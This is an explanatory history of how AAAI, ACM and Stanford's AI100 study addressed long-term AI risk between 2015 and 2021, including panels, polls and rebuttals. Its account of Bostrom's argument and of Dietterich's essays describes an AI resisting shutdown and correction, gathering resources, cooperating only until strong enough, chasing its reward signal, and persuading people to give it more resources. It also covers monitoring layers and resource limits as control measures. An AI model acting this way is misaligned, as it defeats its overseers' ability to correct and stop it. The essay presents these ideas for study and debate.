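# What professional AI bodies officially said about long-term AI risk, 2015 to 2021

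## The bodies, the worry they were answering, and an earlier verdict from 2009

Between 2015 and 2021, the main professional and academic bodies in artificial intelligence published reports, codes of ethics and articles that touched on the long-term risk of AI. This is the risk that AI systems far more capable than those of the day could escape human control and do harm on a vast scale, up to human extinction. Few of the bodies' members worked on the question. The best-known answer came from a panel of experts at Stanford University, who reported in 2016 that they had found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Of the other bodies, a few took the risk seriously and the rest did not address it.

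Four bodies come up repeatedly. AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, is the main scientific society for AI research and publishes a quarterly, AI Magazine. ACM, the Association for Computing Machinery, is the largest society of computing professionals, only some of whom are AI researchers. IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional society for engineers that also writes technical standards. AI100, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, has no members. Stanford hosts it, and a Standing Committee oversees it and appoints a Study Panel about every five years to write a report. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and former president of AAAI, framed the study in a founding memo in 2014.

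### What counts as a body's position

Texts that carry the name of one of these bodies differ a good deal in whose views they represent, though people often cite any of them as the view of "AAAI" or even of "the field".

A code of ethics is the most binding kind of official statement, because the body's leadership adopts it and it applies to every member. ACM can expel a member who breaks its code. But a code has to be general, because a text that thousands of professionals must follow has little room for disputed forecasts.

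A panel report represents only the views of the people who wrote it. The body or its president picks the panel and publishes the result, but the body's members do not vote on the text, so the report depends heavily on who chooses the panel. For a later study, AAAI's president personally chose 24 researchers, then added a survey of the wider community that drew 475 replies (AAAI, 2025).

An article by a society's president is one officeholder's view. A poll records how the members who replied answered the question as worded, and it binds nobody. An officer's signature on an open letter is even weaker evidence of a body's position, because signatories usually add their titles only to identify themselves. It does show what the body's leaders were willing to sign.

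### The worry

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as a hypothetical intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) need only match skilled humans across most cognitive tasks, though the bodies discussed here do not agree on an exact definition. An intelligence explosion is one proposed route from AGI to superintelligence. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a better one still, and so on, and that capability would rise rapidly as a result. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge later popularised the word "singularity" for the break in history that would follow.

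Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. An intelligence explosion would make this more likely by leaving people less time to notice that something was wrong, but loss of control could also happen if AI systems became very capable slowly.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the worry in the form that officials of these bodies answered over the next several years. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gave a short version for AI researchers. Its lead author, Stuart Russell, is a Berkeley professor and co-author of the field's standard textbook.

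The argument begins with how hard it is to state a goal. The textbook's example is a robot vacuum cleaner instructed to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, forever. The designer wanted a clean floor but specified the amount of dirt cleaned up instead. Broader goals are harder to specify. Nobody can yet write down a goal that captures even a single body of law, and laws are written on the assumption that people will apply them sensibly. Training by reward does not remove the difficulty, because a capable enough system may pursue the reward signal itself instead of the behaviour the signal was meant to encourage.

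When ordinary software has a badly stated goal, people can switch it off and fix it. The second step of the argument is that a capable AI system with a slightly wrong goal would resist this correction. A system that picks whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid anything that would stop it, including shutdown, repurposing and changes to its goals. It will also tend to gather resources, information and freedom of action, because these help with almost any task. Bostrom added that such a system might cooperate for as long as it was too weak to resist.

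The worry doesn't depend on malice or consciousness, but it does assume that future systems will pursue goals in this consistent way, that they will be capable enough to resist effectively, and that nobody will find a workable design for a system that accepts correction (a "corrigible" system). Critics can dispute these assumptions, and Russell and colleagues treated them as open research questions. They wrote that capable systems would "often" be subject to such pressures, and asked for research on when gathering resources really is the best strategy.

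They argued that a non-negligible chance of success in building such systems was enough to justify a modest research budget now, just as a household insures itself against fire without expecting one. To warn against overconfidence, they recalled that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

### How it reached the news

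Late in 2014, Elon Musk guessed that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat, and Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. The following May, Markoff (2015) wrote in the New York Times article *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away* that Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates had all recently voiced alarm over self-aware machines out to do harm. Gates had told an interviewer, "I don't understand why some people are not concerned." Markoff's summary resembles films more than Bostrom's argument, in which self-awareness and ill will play no part. The difference matters for reading the official statements, since an author can refute the film version without refuting Bostrom's argument.

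Meanwhile, the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit whose founders included the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gathered AI builders, economists, lawyers and ethicists in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the ground rules, which barred the media and prohibited sharing anyone's remarks without permission. The public results were a list of research priorities and an open letter.

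The institute's page for the letter is dated October, but CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, had already reported the letter on 11 January in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), with just over 70 signatures from scientists and safety researchers.

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, is mildly worded. It mentions "potential pitfalls" but not superintelligence or extinction, recommends research on making AI robust and beneficial, and sums up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." A researcher who thought Bostrom quite wrong could comfortably sign it, so the signatures are weak evidence of fear and better evidence that the subject had become respectable.

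Several AAAI leaders signed, including Tom Dietterich, its president at the time, and former presidents Horvitz, Tom Mitchell and Alan Mackworth. Francesca Rossi, who co-chaired AAAI's committee on the impact of AI and ethical issues, and Bart Selman of Cornell, who had co-chaired an AAAI panel on the long-term future, also signed. So did Moshe Vardi, editor-in-chief of ACM's flagship magazine.

AAAI's own magazine, AI Magazine, then printed both texts in its Winter 2015 issue. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence: An Open Letter* (2015) appeared under "Letters to the Editor", with a note that nearly 7,000 people had signed it. The research priorities ran as an article by Russell and his two co-authors. AAAI's president signed the letter, but AAAI as a body adopted neither text.

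### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

Both texts cite a 2009 AAAI panel that considered whether people could lose control of AI and reached a reassuring conclusion.

Horvitz, then AAAI's president, convened the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008 and chaired it with Selman. He told The New York Times for *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that AAAI would sooner or later have to make "some sort of statement or assessment", given how much people were talking about intelligent machines. The panel's terms of reference, which AAAI still publishes, mention Good and Vinge and include responding to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences".

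The panel had 25 members, counting the two chairs, and included Mitchell, Dietterich, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz, Manuela Veloso and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. All were established researchers, and no outside proponent of the worry, such as Vinge or Bostrom, had a seat. Members talked by email and telephone for several months in three groups, one on pace, concerns and control, another on nearer-term disruption, and a third on ethics and law. Nineteen of them met at Asilomar in California on 21 and 22 February 2009 (the Times gives the 25th). The chairs chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on safeguards for recombinant DNA.

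Horvitz and Selman (2009) presented the findings that August in a short interim report, in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The report described "overall skepticism" among panelists about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity, and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group on control went further and suggested telling people and organisations about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". It also advised scientists to explain why they were comfortable and to turn attention to shorter-term problems that someone could act on.

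The report does not contain that rationale. Horvitz and Selman gave no probability or date, and no objection to Good's reasoning about machines that design better machines. They traced the worry to lay people, novelists, film-makers and futurists, which doesn't show whether it is justified. They came closest to an argument when explaining why AI in 2009 differed from genetics in 1975. The biologists had been facing fast and sudden progress, whereas AI had advanced gracefully, at a pace its own scientists called "somewhat disappointing". That is a fair reason to think the danger was not close, but it is little help in judging whether the danger would ever come, which a panel on long-term futures had met to consider.

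The same few paragraphs also report that some panelists wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" and to work out how likely its different versions were. Researchers can hold a low estimate and still want a better one, but advising outreach about low likelihood before the term was well defined put the public message ahead of the analysis. A final report might have supplied that analysis. Horvitz and Selman (2012), in a reprint of *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, still described it as not yet issued, and AAAI's page on the panel lists only the chairs' report, some briefing slides and the Times article.

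The panel was not unanimous. David McAllester chaired the group on pace and control, and a few days after the Times story a fellow computer scientist described his views in a blog post, Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* (2009). McAllester expected two milestones: computers that people can converse with easily, and then an "AI chain reaction" in which a computer improves itself repeatedly. He would not commit to a date, but thought machines could out-think humans within the next couple of decades and definitely would eventually. The only trace of this in the interim report is the word "overall". Horvitz and Selman recorded one worry that the panel took seriously, that criminals or hostile governments might build malware able to learn about its targets and act in secret.

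The 2012 reprint included two replies. Vinge, whose idea the panel had doubted, was untroubled by the criticism and agreed that better collaboration between people and machines was the most important safeguard. Itamar Arel, a machine-learning researcher, was more critical. He read the report as a product of the field's disappointment with itself and warned that a breakthrough might still come, perhaps from brain-inspired research such as deep learning. He wrote that dismissing the scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

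Opinion did move. At least eight of the panel's 25 members were among the early signatories of the 2015 letter. Russell and colleagues quoted the panel's passage on the intelligence explosion in support of further research, but they replaced the words on scepticism about loss of control with an ellipsis and ended the quotation just before the advice to reassure the public.

Selman gave one of his two explanations for the change in *Intelligence Explosion*, an undated set of slides for a talk. He recalled that the panel had felt no great urgency and had thought the warnings, which came from outside the field, too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently. The main reason, he thought, was that machine perception had begun to work. For decades, researchers had written planning and reasoning programs that assumed some other system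 would handle seeing and hearing, and now such systems existed. He added that the success of deep neural networks had surprised the field because many researchers had given up on them. If he is right, the panel's view that progress in AI was slow and disappointing, which was the only reassurance it published, was a poor guide to even the next five years.

Selman gave his second account in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), when he was president of AAAI. He said that the panel had thought it "almost too early to worry", and that this had been correct for 2008, when AI was still an academic discipline. He credited Russell and Tegmark with bringing the concerns forward, and put AGI perhaps 20 to 25 years away. Selman co-founded a research centre devoted to keeping AI compatible with human values, so he is not a neutral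 witness. But he also co-authored the 2009 report, and he did not claim that anyone had found a new argument since then. He said the difference was that the systems now worked and companies were investing heavily in them. Asked whether existential risk belonged at AAAI, he said there was room for it and he would encourage papers on it, though he had not personally seen one among the roughly 10,000 submissions to its conference.

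## AAAI in 2015 and 2016: an article by its president and a poll of its fellows

Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, was president of AAAI when the warnings from Musk and Hawking reached the newspapers. He and Eric Horvitz, who had convened the 2008–09 panel, were the second and third signatories of the January 2015 open letter, after Stuart Russell. Later that month, during AAAI's winter conference in Austin, they responded to the warnings on the blog of the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes computing research. *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) treated talk of superintelligence as one of the anxieties that new technologies naturally bring. ACM's flagship magazine, *Communications of the ACM*, published a revised version that October.

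The October version omits a sentence from January, in which Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that AI doomsday scenarios "belong more in the realm of science fiction than science fact". The passage is still quoted in a thread on the forum LessWrong titled *(misleading title removed)*. The person who started the thread had read the essay as a dismissal, as some of the press had, and complained that Dietterich and Horvitz never considered whether superintelligence would make control qualitatively harder. Other members objected that the quotation stopped mid-paragraph and that both men had just signed the open letter. The complaint about superintelligence still partly applies to the October version, but the charge of dismissal mostly does not.

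### Five risks

In *Rise of Concerns about AI*, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) asked computer scientists to focus on five classes of risk, all arising from systems that people were already beginning to trust with high-stakes decisions.

They first discussed software bugs. Errors in ordinary software have killed people and caused large financial losses, but engineers have learned to test and verify software for autopilots and spacecraft to a high standard. This is harder with machine learning, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a learned system will behave properly or cope with situations its designers did not foresee. Dietterich and Horvitz suggested adding a second layer of software that continually monitors the first, checks its behaviour against the designers' intentions, and intervenes or raises an alarm when the two differ.

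The two discussed cyberattacks next. AI systems are as vulnerable as any other software, and they give attackers new ways in. Someone who can tamper with the training data, or with the preferences a system uses to weigh outcomes, can change what the system does. They wanted confidence that a system could survive a large-scale attack before anyone put it in charge of high-stakes decisions.

They named the third class after the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who sets a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. In their example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and it drives at 125 miles an hour. In their January version, the car drove at 300 and ran over pedestrians. The fault here lies in the instruction. As a remedy, they proposed a system that works out what people mean, checks whether most people would find the requested behaviour reasonable,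 and recognises when to stop and "ask for directions".

The fourth class, shared autonomy, concerns the transfer of control between a person and a machine. Some airline accidents have happened when pilots took over from autopilots, because a pilot who has not been paying close attention does not understand the situation in detail. AI might help by predicting when it will need a human and preparing that person in time.

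Last, they listed the effects of automation on jobs and the distribution of wealth. They thought automation was at least partly responsible for the growing gap between output per person and median wages, and that finding answers was a job more for economists and policymakers than for computer scientists.

Dietterich and Horvitz did not treat superintelligence as a separate class of risk. They wrote that many of the scenarios of out-of-control superintelligence were variations on the Sorcerer's Apprentice. That fairly describes the half of Bostrom's argument about how hard it is to state a goal, but it leaves out the half about resistance to correction. They did write that a system should "always be open for feedback", and a system that reliably met this requirement would solve much of the problem, but they did not discuss why a very capable system might fail to meet it. They also wrote, "This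 is not a new problem." That is true, but the solution they described, a machine that reliably understands what people intend, did not exist.

### Runaway improvement

The article has one paragraph on the intelligence explosion, before the list of five. Dietterich and Horvitz attributed the fears to prominent people "mostly from outside of computer science", citing Bostrom. They wrote that nobody had done formal work to explore in depth whether an AI system could repeatedly improve itself, and that the process "runs counter to our current understandings" of the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. But they said self-design might still lead to "significant jumps in competencies".

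The middle comment is the only technical objection to an intelligence explosion in the article, which does not expand on it. Dietterich had done so that year in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (Dietterich, 2015), an essay for the website Edge. He explained that virtually all interesting problems of inference, such as finding the best strategy in a game or proving a theorem, belong to a class that computer scientists call NP-hard. As far as anyone knows, the work needed to solve such a problem grows exponentially with its size. If each extra element in a planning problem doubles the work, a machine a thousand times faster than today's could handle only about ten more elements, because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024. A system that repeatedly made itself faster would therefore get diminishing returns.

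This is a serious reason to doubt that intelligence would grow without limit, but a weaker reason to think that growth would stop near the human level, since human brains work under the same constraint and the argument leaves open how far intelligence could exceed theirs. Dietterich identified another gap himself. Algorithms usually improve when someone finds a simplifying structure in a problem that lets a program avoid an exponential amount of computation, and few computer scientists would claim that there are no more such structures to find.

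So he went on to ask what a runaway process would need, and listed four steps:

1. The system must be able to run experiments on the world, because pure reasoning extends knowledge only in special cases such as mathematics.
2. The experiments must keep turning up new simplifying structures.
3. The system must design and build new computing devices and algorithms that exploit what it has found.
4. It must give those new devices autonomy and resources, so that they can repeat the process.

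Dietterich thought the first and third steps were clearly feasible, and that the first three together were harmless and potentially very beneficial. He saw the danger in the fourth, which no system he knew of had taken. He expected most of the "offspring" to fail, as most new devices do, but wrote that with enough repetition "we cannot rule out the possibility of an intelligence explosion." He considered regulating research on the third step but judged that such rules would be difficult to enforce. He instead proposed intervening at the fourth step, by limiting the resources that an automated designer can give its designs and by not granting autonomy to systems that people neither understand nor control.

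He anticipated the objection that a devious system might talk people into giving it more resources. He replied that this makes great science fiction, but that in practice limiting resources is easy and engineers do it every day when they test new devices. This reply is weaker than the rest of the essay, because those devices are not trying to get more resources, whereas the systems in Bostrom's argument would be. The two sides disagree about whether engineers' everyday experience carries over to such systems.

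Dietterich was blunter in the video that Communications of the ACM made to go with the October article. He said there was no reason to expect "some sort of threshold phenomenon" and mocked the notion that an intelligence chain reaction would start if someone brought enough "smartonium" together. In both the article and the video he denied that an intelligence explosion could happen by accident, but he added only in the article that someone could conceivably build one.

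The October article also describes a scenario that does not require superintelligence, though much of the public argument at the time was about whether machines would ever become cleverer than people. Dietterich and Horvitz imagined an autonomous system with access to dangerous resources, such as large weapons systems, major portions of the world's financial markets, or machines that can synthesise billions of biologically active molecules. They wrote that such a system could be especially dangerous without careful human oversight and failsafes, and that it "would not need to be particularly intelligent".

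### What they asked for, and on whose behalf

The two wanted most of the effort to go to near-term problems. They urged researchers, companies and government funders to do more on software quality, cybersecurity and how people and machines work together. Dietterich's own priorities were similar. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich 2017), his presidential address as printed in AI Magazine, described eight ideas for making AI robust both to uncertainties that a system's models represent and to things they leave out.

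But they also asked for work on the long term, in stronger words than the 2009 panel's. They wrote that computer scientists "must continue to investigate and address" possible loss of control, however it might come about, "even if we judge the risks to be very small" and distant. The phrasing leaves it unclear whether they did judge the risks that way. They called for deeper study of how superintelligence or anything else might lead to "even temporary" losses of control. If researchers found a significant risk, they should develop safety practices to neutralise or minimise it. They suggested doing this through focused research, meetings, and efforts like the 2008–09 panel and the One Hundred Year Study, both of which Horvitz had started.

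Russell and his co-authors had proposed a different order of work that year. Dietterich and Horvitz would first establish that the risk was significant and then look for safeguards, while Russell's group thought a non-negligible chance of very capable AI was enough reason to start on safeguards at once. Which order is right depends largely on how long the safeguards would take to develop.

The article is not an official AAAI statement. It appeared as a "Viewpoint", an opinion piece, in another society's magazine, and its two authors held the copyright. "We" refers to the two of them, to computer scientists or to people in general, but never to AAAI. A note at the end lists their AAAI roles, including Horvitz's seats on its strategic planning board and ethics committee, but the article doesn't mention a vote, committee approval or endorsement by AAAI. It is good evidence of what AAAI's president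 and a well-connected predecessor thought in 2015, but it doesn't show how many members agreed.

### A poll of the fellows

In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows on behalf of Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI. AAAI elects fellows for significant and sustained contributions, usually over at least ten years, so the survey polled senior researchers. Etzioni reported the results in MIT Technology Review on 20 September 2016, and AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records the wording and the figures.

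The poll quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and had one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Of the 193 fellows polled, 80 (41%) replied. The numbers of people in the last column are calculated from the percentages.

| Answer | Share of replies | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
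| Never | 25% | 20 |

At the AAAI conference in January 2015, Etzioni had already told a reporter that AI "will empower us not exterminate us", according to CIO's *Scientists say AI fears unfounded, could hinder tech advances* (2015). He thought long-term attention to the future of AI was appropriate, but worried that frightening one-liners would slow research or lead to funding cuts. Sonia Chernova, a roboticist at the conference, said that researchers were taking the subject seriously but did not feel "any kind of imminent concern right now".

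The last two rows add up to 92.5% of respondents, who either put superintelligence more than 25 years away or ruled it out. Etzioni called anything past 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that the experts did not regard superintelligence as a threat. The original headline was a flat statement that experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity, and according to the subtitle, few of "the people who should really know" believed that it was. By 2019 the article had a milder title, "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think".

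### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell, who had been polled, objected that his answer of "more than 25 years" had been counted as evidence that he saw no threat.

Dafoe and Russell's main objection was that Etzioni had asked only about a date and inferred from the answers whether people saw a threat. The inference works only if people do not worry about things more than 25 years off, and Dafoe and Russell pointed out that by the same reasoning everyone should ignore climate change. The comparison is imperfect, since the warming is already under way and scientists can measure it, but it shows that distance alone does not make a danger unimportant. Bostrom's case did not depend on an early date either. He had written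 that his book did not assume a big breakthrough was near, and he thought the surveys he cited gave too little weight to late arrival.

They also denied that the poll contradicted those surveys. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, the median respondent in the earlier surveys gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and the group as a whole gave a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years. Someone with those views in 2016 would have expected superintelligence after 2041 and ticked "more than 25 years". The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford, reported in a short notice that a more detailed analysis by the two authors had found the results of the two surveys similar. The notice also lists Dafoe as a research associate of the institute, a tie to Bostrom that his magazine byline left out.

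Unlike Etzioni's survey, the earlier surveys included a question about consequences. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of the respondents among the 100 most cited AI researchers saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". This is better evidence of how worried researchers were than a predicted date is, but the figure combines the two outcomes, so it doesn't show how many of them feared extinction.

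Dafoe and Russell also made two smaller points about how Etzioni had argued. He had complained that gloomy predictions overlook benefits such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. They replied that nobody accuses nuclear engineers who study meltdowns of forgetting the benefits of cheap electricity, and that Bostrom expected enormous benefits if people solved the problem of control. They also jokingly suggested that the same poll could support the headline "75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable", since 60 of the 80 fellows expected superintelligence at some point.

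Etzioni's response, dated 2 November 2016, appears at the end of their article. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said Bostrom had accepted the apology. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and thought a recent White House report on AI had eased that problem somewhat. He wrote that scientists should judge claims about risk on data, and that his article had offered unique data. He did not answer the main objection, saying only that the two sides differed on many details and that "time will tell".

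### What the poll can support

The poll is decent evidence that few senior AI researchers in 2016 expected superintelligence before about 2041. Only six of the 80 respondents did, and none expected it within ten years. But 113 fellows did not answer, and they may have thought differently. Each respondent could also give only one answer. A fellow who saw a one-in-five chance of superintelligence within 25 years, and otherwise expected it later, would sensibly have ticked "more than 25 years", though most people would not accept a one-in-five chance of a catastrophe.

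The poll barely measured worry. The 20 fellows who answered "never" presumably did not fear superintelligence, though they might well have feared the autonomous system with too many resources that Dietterich and Horvitz had described. The 54 who chose "more than 25 years" could have meant 2045 or 2500, and could have been anxious or calm. At least one of them, Russell, was worried. Etzioni treated a distant date as a reason not to worry, but Dietterich, AAAI's president, had already declined to do so when he and Horvitz wrote that researchers must keep investigating loss of control even if they thought it a remote prospect.

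A larger 2016 survey asked researchers whether they were worried about AI. According to Slate Star Codex, it went to 1,634 researchers, and 352 replied.

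## The 2016 Stanford report: "no cause for concern"

In the same month as his poll, Etzioni also co-wrote a reassuring report with 16 others, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016). It came out on 1 September and was the first report of the One Hundred Year Study (AI100). Horvitz had listed loss of control among the subjects he wanted the study to examine, but the first panel had instructions to focus on other subjects.

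### A study meant to last a century

Horvitz (2014), in *Reflections and Framing*, traced the idea to the AAAI panel he had convened in 2008. The panel raised more questions than one meeting could settle, and he wanted a programme that would return to them for a hundred years and keep an archive of earlier experts' views. He took the proposal to Stanford early in 2014 because he thought a university would be the most stable host, and Stanford accepted it that June. The endowment is meant to last "for as long as Stanford exists", according to Horvitz's (2016) slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*.

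Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist at Harvard, chaired the seven-member first Standing Committee, which framed the first report. Four members (Grosz, Horvitz, Mitchell and Mackworth) had sat on the 2008–09 panel, signed the January 2015 open letter, or both, so the committee already knew the concerns about long-term AI risk well.

In his founding memo, Horvitz suggested 18 topics, ranging from privacy and warfare to the philosophy of mind. One was "Loss of control of AI systems". He asked whether the feared outcomes were possible, how they could come about, and what research would help people understand a dangerous superintelligence or an intelligence explosion. He allowed that control might be lost slowly as well as suddenly. Studies could reduce anxieties, he wrote, by showing that the outcomes were infeasible or by offering guidance on making them less likely. He didn't mention that a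 study might find the danger real and hard to reduce.

Horvitz also treated fears of superintelligence as a subject for research in the memo. He asked what lay behind them, how popular media contributed to them, and whether anxiety "that some consider premature or erroneous" could slow or stop valuable work. He expected the harm from delays in using AI, in healthcare for example, to continue to outweigh the concerns that some people had raised. A separate topic, safety and autonomy, covered practical work on control, such as proving that an autonomous system will stay within safe limits, or building one that recognises when it doesn't know enough to act and asks a person for help.

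### The charge to the first panel

The organisers expected to have several years to prepare, according to *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz and Stone, 2018), but within a few months AI was attracting so much public attention that the committee shortened the schedule. It wrote the panel's charge in the summer of 2015, and the panel, chaired by Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, began work that autumn. Members met online to choose topics, drafted sections in one day at the AAAI conference in February 2016, and agreed on their main messages in July.

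Most of the 17 were AI researchers from universities and companies, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks. The rest included Ryan Calo, a law professor, and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Neither Russell nor Bostrom was a member. The panel later thanked Grosz for "mediating between two large, very passionate committees", so there was evidently some disagreement, but the members did not record its subject.

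The Standing Committee had considered a survey of AI's subfields, a study of one technology such as machine learning, and a study of one area of application such as healthcare. It settled on "AI and Life in 2030" because it wanted the panel to look at many technologies together in a real social setting. It chose cities because most people live in them, and narrowed the setting to a typical North American city because there wasn't time to consider how cities vary around the world. The panel then picked eight domains: transportation, home and service robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety and security, employment and the workplace, and entertainment.

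These were reasonable choices for a report on daily life, but together they nearly ruled out any finding about loss of control. The main reason was the 15-year horizon. Few of the fellows in Etzioni's poll expected superintelligence even within 25 years, so the panel would have had little to report about it even if every member had deeply feared it.

Dividing the subject into domains had a similar effect, because an AI system that escaped human control would not fit under a heading such as transport or entertainment. The focus on cities also put military uses out of scope, although the Standing Committee said it did not mean to play down their importance and mentioned "potentially destabilizing developments and deployments". The exclusion left out weapons systems, one of the dangers that Dietterich and Horvitz had named a year earlier.

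The charge is only part of the explanation, because it asked the panel to deliberate on ethical and policy challenges, which left room for a paragraph on the long term. AI100's panel did look past 2030 when it discussed work and wealth. It wrote that in the long run "a majority of citizens may find the value of their labor insufficient" to pay for an acceptable standard of living. It also thought it "not too soon" for a debate about how to share the wealth that AI would create, but it did not address whether it was too soon to debate control of AI.

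### The passages on danger

The report's most quoted passage is in its executive summary, where AI100's panel dismissed "the more fantastic predictions" of the popular press and "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind." The word "imminent" limits the claim to the near term, and two sentences later the panel gave its period as the years up to 2030. The sentence literally means that the panel did not expect AI to threaten humanity within about 15 years, which few of the people who were worried would have disputed.

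The panel worded "no cause for concern" as a finding, but its report has no section on the question. The sentence is better understood as the members' shared opinion than as the result of an investigation. It is also a reply to newspapers. The panel did not state or answer the argument in Bostrom's book, so a reader cannot tell which part, if any, the members rejected.

The panel gives its reason in the next sentence: "No machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent have been developed". It added that such machines were unlikely to appear "in the near future". Hardly anyone in 2016 would have disputed the first claim. The second is a forecast without a date, and because the panel left "self-sustaining" and "intent" undefined, it is hard to know what sort of machine would prove it wrong.

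The panel's closest support for the forecast was its repeated point that AI systems were specialised. It knew of no "general purpose" AI, and each application had taken "years of focused research and a careful, unique construction". That is a good reason to doubt that a general system was only a few years away, as long as researchers kept building AI in the same way. It is a weaker reason to doubt that machines would soon pursue goals, because a specialised system can pursue a goal too, as a chess program does.

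The panel listed reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from experience to make sequences of decisions, among the "hot" areas of research. It thought the method promised to lead towards AI that takes actions in the real world. Of the areas on the list, this was the most directly concerned with machines that pursue goals, but the panel did not connect it with the forecast.

The panel's test also differs from the one in Bostrom's argument, in which a system with no built-in drive to survive would still resist being switched off in order to finish its task. The report's overview doesn't address this argument either. The panel judged there that near-term systems were unlikely to "autonomously choose to inflict harm on people", which covers a hostile machine but not an indifferent one that does harm because its goal was badly stated.

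In the first paragraph of the overview, just after calling the frightening portrayals of AI in films and novels fictional, the panel wrote that, unlike in the movies, "there is no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or ..." The claim that such robots are probably not even possible goes beyond the near future and is far stronger than anything in the executive summary, but the panel gave no reason for it.

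A few pages later, the AI100 panel placed all intelligence on a single spectrum and wrote that the difference between a calculator and a human brain was "not one of kind, but of scale, speed, degree of autonomy, and generality." It added that many systems, such as those that schedule thousands of flights a day at an airport, already exceeded human intelligence, at least in speed. If the differences are all of degree, it is hard to see what would stop machines at the human level.

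On a more charitable reading, a "race" of "robots" suggests a population of walking machines, as in a film. The panel had practical grounds for doubting that, since it expected the high cost of reliable mechanical parts to confine commercial robots to narrow jobs for the foreseeable future. On this reading the sentence may well be right, but it has no bearing on superintelligent software, which would not need a body. If the panel did mean superintelligence, it disagreed with most of the fellows in Etzioni's poll, who expected superintelligence to arrive eventually.

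The policy chapter also bears on the intelligence explosion, though the panel did not use the term there. The panel predicted that people would develop and introduce AI "gradually—not in sudden, unexpected jumps in the techniques themselves", which would make it easier for society to adapt. It based this on the fact that AI products had so far improved in small steps. But the panel had opened its executive summary by calling the field's progress "patchy and unpredictable", and it acknowledged that a small improvement in technique, computing power or data could occasionally lead to a "game-changing" application. The history of small steps is some evidence that progress would stay gradual, but it cannot settle whether that would hold once AI systems did much of the research, because that had never happened.

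### What the panel feared instead

AI100's panel was more worried about public alarm over AI than about AI itself. It wrote that approaching AI mainly with "fear and suspicion" would lead to missteps that slow the technology "or drive it underground", hindering work on safety and reliability. A ban might well have that effect, but the panel offered no example. Concern about safety can also persuade governments and companies to fund safety research, as participants in the San Juan conference had hoped.

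The panel also feared regulation by people who did not understand AI. It warned that misunderstanding "against a background of scare-mongering" could turn the public against technologies that might benefit everyone, which it called a "tragic mistake". Its consensus was that attempts to regulate AI in general would be misguided, because AI had no clear definition and the risks differed from one domain to another. The panel preferred separate rules for separate industries. This works well for medical devices and drones, where American agencies already had authority. It works less well for a danger that comes from a system's general abilities, whatever industry uses it, but the panel saw no general AI and so had little reason to consider that case.

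The evidence on regulation came from a study of privacy law in the United States and four European countries. Strict, detailed rules in Spain and France had led companies to concentrate on avoiding fines. The United States and Germany had set vaguer goals, backed by tough transparency requirements and real enforcement, and companies there had hired professional privacy staff and taken more responsibility. The panel recommended the second approach for AI. Deirdre Mulligan, who co-wrote the study, sat on the Standing Committee.

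The panel took people's misuse of AI seriously. It mentioned predictive policing that might lead to unjustified monitoring of innocent people, automated calls designed to suppress votes, and media companies that might control what each person sees online. It also discussed unintended harms, such as discrimination learned from biased data, and benefits that go to "a fortunate few".

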